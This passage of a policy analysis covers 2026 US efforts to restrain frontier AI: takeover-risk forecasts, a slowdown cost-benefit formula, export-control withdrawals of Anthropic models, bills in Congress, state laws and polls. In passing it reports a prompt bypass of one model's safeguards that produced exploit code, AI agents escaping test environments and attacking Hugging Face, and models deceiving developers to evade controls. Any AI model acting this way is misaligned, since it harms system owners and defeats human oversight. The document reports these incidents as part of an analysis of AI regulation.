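Professional forecasters are much less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters also gave AI only about a 2 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did win gold. That is a reason to trust their AI forecasts less, though they could have misjudged the speed of progress and still be right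 about the danger.

Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so the survey doesn't show that learning the argument would change anyone's mind.

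All these surveys came before the July break-in. They are better evidence that informed people disagree about the risk than of how large the risk is.

### When a mandate would be worth its cost

Officials and their critics both compare two dangers, although they seldom write the comparison down. A mandatory slowdown is worth having if

*r × p × T > q × R + C*

where

- *p* is the chance of a takeover without a mandate,
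- *r* is the share of that chance which the mandate removes,
- *T* is the loss from a takeover,
- *q* is the amount by which the mandate raises the chance that a rival wins the race,
- *R* is the loss if the rival does win, and
- *C* covers all other costs, such as delayed products and compliance.

As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 5 percent and a mandate would remove a fifth of it. The left side is then 0.20 × 0.05 × *T*, or 1 percent of *T*. Suppose also that the mandate makes a Chinese victory 10 percentage points more likely, and that such a victory would be a tenth as bad as a takeover. The risk from the race is then 0.10 × 0.10 × *T*, which is also 1 percent of *T*. With these numbers, any other drawback would mean the mandate does more harm than good.

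Based on Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's economic benefits, a four-month delay would cost about $75 billion a year, or $750 billion over ten years (*C*). If a takeover were only as bad as losing ten years of American output, which is far too low an estimate, *T* would be $320 trillion and *C* would be about 0.23 percent of it. The chance of takeover would then have to exceed about 6.2 percent, instead of 5 percent, to justify the delay. *C* would matter less if *T* were higher.

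Each of the officials' claims is really a claim about one or two of these terms:

| Claim | Term | Effect if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is a hoax | *p* | Close to zero, so no mandate can pay |
| The warners have bad motives | *p* and *C* | Their estimates deserve less weight, and rules they design may cost more |
| The warnings come without solutions | *r* | Small, because extra time would not produce a remedy |
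| Worried companies can slow down themselves | *r* | Small, because a mandate adds little to what they do anyway |
| A capable president is the safeguard | *p* and *r* | Both smaller, if the president would act in time without a mandate |
| Whoever wins AI wins | *R* | Very large, perhaps close to *T* |

The claim that AI takeover is a "hoax" is the only one that would settle the question of a mandatory slowdown by itself. If the probability of an AI takeover is zero, the arguments about China, antitrust law and the quality of a regulator are unnecessary. But officials have given the least evidence for this claim.

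Someone who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" could take the danger of AI takeover seriously and still oppose a mandatory slowdown. If a Chinese victory were as bad as a takeover, a mandate that cut the risk of takeover by a fifth, from 5 percent to 4 percent, would be worthwhile only if it raised China's chance of winning by less than 1 percentage point. But the recursive self-improvement that could make a Chinese victory permanent would probably also increase the risk of takeover.

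Much also depends on the length of the slowdown, because a longer one tends to raise both *r* and *q*. With *p* at 5 percent and *R* at a tenth of *T*, a mandate does more good than harm, before counting its other drawbacks, whenever *r* is more than twice *q*. A short waiting period might remove only 4 percent of the danger, but it would easily meet that condition if it raised China's chance by 1 percentage point. It would still do more good than harm with any *p* above 2.5 percent, which is half the median in the 2023 survey of researchers and more than six times the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

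## How the government restrains AI companies without a general mandate

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Both delays were shorter than Amodei's proposed waiting period, but they disrupted products that customers were already using or expecting. Officials did this without any law on AI, using a voluntary programme, an export control letter to a single company and a request that OpenAI could legally have refused.

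### The June executive order

Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the executive order on May 21 because he disliked the draft, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks, who had left the White House two months earlier, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2, which cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

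The text, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, sets out a process in four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold.
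3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. But a company can ignore the whole process without breaking the law. The order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or advance approval, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government.

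Trump could hardly have gone further on his own authority. J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security, a legal publication, that the order invokes no statute, and that a compulsory permit system would need either an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Critics who thought the order too weak wanted such a law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order has the basic parts of a workable system but should have been mandatory.

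The process also covers only the danger from hacking. It would not apply to a model that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking, although a model that good at programming would probably be good at hacking too.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

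Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the findings to Bessent. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble that ended on Friday, June 12, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter.

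From that evening, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal charges for a breach. A wilful violation of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

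Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without a hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed Lutnick's decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

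The restriction had no end date and no published condition for lifting it. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and customers could use it again on July 1.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment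 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The bypass was probably not an emergency. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. If so, the withdrawal kept very little from Chinese military intelligence. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Officials also had only a day to judge whether a narrow bypass might lead to a wider one, in a model whose developer considered it better at exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people.

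With the letter, the government also briefly restricted how a company used a frontier model internally, though only according to its employees' nationality. For 14 days, Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the company's newest models in their work, including any research on AI. The restriction happened to resemble the waiting period that Amodei later proposed, and Anthropic's voluntary waiting period in November was also 14 days.

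### Whether using a model is an export

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets the department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

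Both apply only if there is an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and receives text back, without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

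The government's best reply is that access may gradually give away the technology through distillation, which means copying a model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the form a computer runs, yet showing a foreigner object code does not count as an export under these rules. The comparison is good, but the Treasury's complaints about Chinese distillation suggest that distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing source code.

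A second problem is that Lutnick's restriction applied to countries outside the military intelligence provision, which covers a defined group that includes China and Russia. Even a Canadian using Fable 5 in Toronto was covered by the restriction. Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports the fear about military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

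The administration has not been consistent either. The November chip rule restricts shipments to foreign data centres because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no clear authority over renting the chips out. If renting a chip is not an export, it is hard to see why querying a model that runs on one would be.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, which probably left a judge little to rule on. Lutnick or a successor could send another such letter at any time, and challenging it would be difficult. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so a company generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

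### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It had not planned any limits and paused at the White House's request, in consultation with Kratsios's office and the National Cyber Director's, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Three months later, Kratsios said on television that a worried company could stop by itself, but OpenAI had paused because of the government's concerns, not its own.

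The request had no legal basis, but it did not need one if OpenAI agreed. The company told officials who its partners were and waited. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and that OpenAI objected to such a process as a long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Until June, companies decided who got their strongest models first. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was making that choice for future releases. ChinaTechNews reprinted CNBC's report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, which may be true in law, but Lutnick had publicly used the word "approve" two weeks earlier.

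### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary process. They reportedly finished in early August and have kept the result secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read it, that officials largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published.

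In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still cannot tell which models the administration's AI testing framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

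Keeping the hacking tests secret is sensible, because publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and would show foreign governments which abilities worry Washington. But that doesn't explain why a start-up cannot find out how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how to dispute it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the body he had earlier called the AI Force. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also to take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

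The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes its task as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The Force has no budget or statutory authority, so it cannot order a company to do anything, but its leaders can give such orders through the agencies they already run.

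Ferguson is the clearest example. Before Trump appointed him to the Force, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, so he coordinates with two companies that he is also investigating. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and sue them for unfair or deceptive practices. Investigating METR may discourage other evaluators from working inside AI companies, because a scandal there could expose them to an investigation too.

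The Force has produced few public results so far. The most visible change since the autumn announcements is in vocabulary. A separate order of September 29 directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and other agencies were adopting the term by mid-November. In December, Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, was still describing what the Force had "a chance to do" (RealClearPolitics, *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win*, 2026).

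### Licensing in practice

The government's tools differ from a mandatory slowdown in whom they bind and, above all, in what they delay:

| Tool | Who must comply | What it delays | Criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | Nobody | Release | Classified tests of hacking ability | None |
| Export control letter | One company | Use of a finished model | Officials' discretion | A lawsuit on narrow grounds |
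| Informal request | Nobody, in law | Release | Unpublished | None |
| Mandatory slowdown | Every frontier developer | Development, release or both | Written into law | Normally the courts |

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps in the first three rows together amount to licensing, though no single one does. His reason is that the administration now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public gets access. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that GPT-5.6 showed that the treatment of Anthropic was not a special case.

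A licensing system also needs a penalty for going ahead without permission. The voluntary programme has none, but every developer has seen Lutnick's letter. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic received it, which casts doubt on how voluntary the programme is. Conner's description fits the events of June and July well. It is harder to know whether it fits every release since then, because the framework is secret and a company may sometimes welcome a government test for its own reasons.

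Even so, this is product licensing. A company could train a model, run thousands of copies and use them to build a successor without entering the voluntary process, as long as it never released the model. The export controls covered internal use only by foreign employees. These tools would have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and they do not address Amodei's main worry.

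### Speed and discretion

The best defence of the administration's approach is its speed. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic released the models and about a day after Jassy raised the alarm. A regulator that had to publish a draft rule and invite comments could not have acted within a week.

Discretion has advantages too. Lutnick could exempt defenders of critical infrastructure after two weeks without amending a law, and companies whose models caused no alarm were not delayed. Mayer Brown observes that the department used the tools it had against what it saw as a serious threat, and that more precise controls could follow. Even Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It makes sense for an official who regards AI takeover as a fantasy but takes hackers seriously to wait until a model poses a specific danger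 and then act on that model alone.

But discretion makes it difficult for companies to know what is safe to release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass. If one such bypass were enough to withdraw a model, nobody could sell a new one. The criterion must therefore be something else, which Lutnick did not state. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the criterion, the evidence, and the conditions for restoring access.

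Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". According to PYMNTS, he blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they later needed. Experts would be scarce under a mandate too, but an agency would at least have a reason to recruit them before the next urgent risk emerges.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government is acting out of caution or revenge. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that one federal court found such a designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another under a different law. Without relying on the theory that the June letter was revenge,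 Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs a process people can trust, especially when the evidence comes from another company. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also sells competing models.

Officials' objections to a mandate also apply to many of these restraints. Sacks warned that regulation would favour the leading companies, and those companies have read a framework that most open-source developers have not. Bessent said the government could not absolve developers of responsibility, yet Anthropic could now tell a court that the commerce secretary had approved Fable 5. RANE warns that the limits on American models could let Chinese rivals win, which is also the administration's main argument against a slowdown.

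More broadly, Rasser complains that Washington has no option between taking no action and shutting a model down. The informal request to OpenAI was a partial exception. Mayer Brown suggests another intermediate option, in which the Commerce Department could publish a control that specifies which technical abilities concern it, so that all developers would know the threshold in advance. That would make the system fairer without an industry-wide slowdown, but it would still depend on the doubtful claim that using a model is an export.

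## Congress, the states and the voters

Congress could regulate frontier models directly, without having to treat their use as an export. It is also the only body that can impose a nationwide slowdown against the president's wishes, because a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. States can pass their own laws. By early December 2026, neither Congress nor any state had ordered AI companies to slow down, and only one of the main proposals in Congress would let an agency limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

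### The Speaker and the dissenters

As Speaker, Mike Johnson largely controls which bills the House votes on, so he can stop a mandate before Trump has to veto it. In the week before Amodei's September essay, Johnson came under pressure to cancel the House recess and pass a law on AI safeguards. On September 13 he told CNN that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because China would then overtake the United States. He proposed that the companies' leaders and lawmakers meet at the White House to "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out" (Womack, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*).

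Johnson did tell NBC the same day that "some guardrails" were necessary and that he would recall the House "if we had a solution" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he sounded firmer, saying that the companies "can self-regulate" and dismissing the idea of a transnational agency for AI (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

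Besides China, Johnson argued that the companies had no consensus on guardrails and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. Both points are true, but they are weak reasons for passing no law. Congress also knows little about aircraft engines or new medicines, and it handles them by setting up agencies that hire people who do. When companies disagree about the rules, somebody else has to choose. Johnson was also rejecting a moratorium, which Amodei had not requested and also opposes. Trump's meeting with executives on September 29 was close to what Johnson had proposed, and it produced a voluntary accord.

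Leading Democrats wanted a law, but they didn't all want the same one. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the party in the House, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". Senator Adam Schiff of California compared the situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every frontier company. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a pause.

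Some Republicans also disagree with Johnson and Trump, though few of them want a slowdown. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a Democratic colleague proposed requiring companies to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before releasing them. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Gizmodo describes Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as a vocal critic of AI. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who campaigns against new data centres, told Womack that she wanted guardrails but also wanted to make sure China did not win the race.

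### What three bills would do to speed

The first serious attempt at a federal law in 2026 would have added federal rules and replaced state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Federally licensed private auditors would have inspected frontier developers, which would have faced penalties of $1 million per violation. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk.

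Advocates of regulation had the opposite complaint. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" because it would override state laws before any federal safeguards existed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would be harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws.

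On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, this version would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Some Democrats supported that compromise. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, Scott Peters of California welcomed uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

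The House did not vote on it. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Meanwhile, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

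Three other proposals led the field by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Their effects on speed differ considerably:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
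|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Status | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
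| Pace of development | No binding safety standards | No explicit limit | Agency can limit growth in capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act would slow companies least. A developer that finished its tests on schedule would lose little time unless officials decided its model was dangerous.

The MONITOR Act would require companies to wait for a decision before every release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. But the Act, like that practice, would not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

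The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, a stage that most of the administration's existing tools do not cover.

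A limit on growth could slow AI much more than a 60-day wait. Suppose CAISI measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, and let that length double only every six months when it would otherwise double every four. Six doublings would then take three years instead of two. That would provide the extra year Amodei hoped for in September, but it would also eliminate a lead of six to twelve months if Chinese labs kept their present pace. The race argument therefore applies most strongly to the bill's most useful power for safety.

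The draft would allow CAISI to set such limits but not require it to. The legislation might pass and survive in court but still slow nobody down if the officials in charge chose not to set any limits.

Two narrower bills would prepare for a slowdown without ordering one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the technical means to stop a system. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the monitoring bill responds directly to the employees' July letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. Officials who dislike a mandate could accept either bill without giving up any of the US lead over China.

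### The veto and the new majority

All these bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Both chambers will have different leaders by then. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, Parekh writes, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation.

The new majority will choose which bills reach the floor, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep one off the schedule. Democrats will chair the committees and control most subpoenas. They could call Lutnick to explain how his department chooses which models to restrict, or demand the administration's unpublished testing framework. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. He has pushed for federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update.

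Winning a majority does not remove the veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate just to overcome a filibuster. A party with the barest possible majorities, 218 representatives and 51 senators, would need this much help from the other side:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| To bring an ordinary bill to a final vote | None | 9 |
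| To override a veto | 72 | 16 |

Each seat beyond a bare majority reduces these numbers by one. Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.

Congress can produce large bipartisan majorities on AI. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill on renting chips to China, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against freezing state AI laws, but neither vote restricted American frontier development. It would be much harder to find 72 House Republicans to support a measure that Trump describes as a gift to China.

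Congress could instead attach a mandate to a bill that the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one of his ten vetoes. That veto was of a defence bill, which he rejected partly because it left the legal protections of online platforms in place. But attaching a mandate to the defence bill would require congressional leaders to risk military funding for an AI rule, and the bill would probably still need Republican votes in the Senate.

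Trump is also more likely to veto some bills than others. He has supported a "kill switch", and the MONITOR Act resembles what his officials already do. He might therefore sign a law on AI testing but not one on the speed of development.

Timing is the other obstacle. Under the SAFE AI draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress overrode a veto on July 1, 2027, those measures would take effect on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before Trump leaves office. If developers released two generations of models a year, they would have released three more by then. For most of that time, only the emergency power would be available, and Trump's commerce secretary would decide whether to use it.

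Congress could get around a reluctant secretary by writing the limit into the statute. A fixed waiting period would bind companies without a further decision by an official, and Congress could let state attorneys general sue companies that ignored it. None of the three main proposals includes a fixed waiting period. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act still have time to add one, since Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they were still taking advice on the text.

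### State laws and the attempts to stop them

States can pass AI laws without the president's signature, so the administration and its allies have tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei called the proposed freeze "too blunt". The Republican-controlled Senate removed the freeze on July 1, and an attempt to revive it in that year's defence bill also failed.

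Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department on December 11, 2025, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

The order has not stopped legislation on frontier models. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act little more than a week later, and Illinois passed a stricter law in July 2026. Parekh writes that Republican and Democratic states alike kept going. These are the main duties in the three leading laws:

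| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

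The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the California and New York rules, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under these laws, a developer that publishes its framework, reports its accidents and passes its audit may develop AI as fast as it likes.

The laws could still provide some of the information needed for a slowdown. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws, unlike the June federal draft, count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical incident. Reports of such incidents would help an agency judge whether safety work was keeping up. The laws probably have a modest effect on companies' behaviour, because New York's maximum fine for a first violation is only $1 million.

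State legislatures have twice gone further, but neither stronger measure became law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law relies on disclosure instead. Even in states under Democratic control, it has been easier to agree on transparency than on blocking a model's release.

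California could try to impose a slowdown itself, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. A company could move its research to another state, and it would argue in court that California was regulating the whole country's commerce. A state law that applied to every model sold to Californians would be harder to avoid, but it would control sales more than development.

Political opinion in Washington has nevertheless moved towards the states' position. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI while a consensus was emerging that developers should publish safety frameworks. By December all three main proposals in Congress treated federal rules as a minimum. Even the White House has adopted part of the states' approach. Its Super Intelligence Force, Hashim and colleagues report, has given frontier developers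 until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins, though the force cannot compel them to do so.

### What voters want

Polls consistently show support for more regulation and less haste. Their questions differ, though, and a voter who wants safety rules does not necessarily want a mandatory slowdown:

| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
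|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | About 1,000 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
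| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe, or never |
| Fox News, July 2026 | Registered voters | Build AI data centres in your area? | 70% oppose, 30% support |

The table paraphrases the questions. Gallup's question is the most useful on regulation because Gallup told people that rules might have drawbacks. But "rules for AI safety and data security" could mean privacy protection as easily as a limit on training, so the 80 percent who chose them did not endorse a mandatory slowdown.

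The polls about slowing down come closer. The organisations that commissioned them favour stricter controls on AI, which is a reason for some caution, and the YouGov poll is more than three years old. In December Transformer, the publication for which Hashim and colleagues write, reported a newer poll in which voters also wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. None of the questions in the table mentions China, so they don't measure how many people would still support a slowdown if they believed the United States would lose its lead as a result. Trump and Johnson emphasise that risk, so a poll that left it out could overstate support for a law once the campaign against it began.

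Opposition to data centres is a separate matter. The Fox News question that Womack reports was about building them near people's homes, where electricity prices, land and noise matter more than AI takeover. The administration has tried to answer the complaint about prices with a pledge that companies will pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centres need. Kremer's group wants local control over data centres but opposes blanket moratoriums on building them.

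Yet this opposition could slow AI sooner than any of the bills. Parekh writes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. If their rules delay enough construction, developers will have less compute for training and customers will have less for existing products, even though nobody will have tested a model or set a safety threshold. This would be a cruder way to slow AI than a waiting period, and it would shrink the American lead more because China's data centres would be unaffected.

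### Money on both sides

The industry is divided in its political spending as well as its arguments. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants one national set of rules instead of separate state laws. An early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta separately planned to spend about $65 million on state races.

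In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. These early sums are not campaign totals, but they suggest that opponents of strict rules began with several times as much money. The gift came seven months before Amodei's first essay on pacing and paid for a campaign about safeguards and transparency, so it should not count as spending on a mandatory slowdown.

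The election gave little sign that the larger budget had turned voters against regulation. Money may matter more in party primaries, where few people vote, and in private, when members of Congress considering an AI bill have to think about their next campaign. Hashim and colleagues cite Irwin's forecast that AI spending in the 2028 elections will far exceed that in the midterms.

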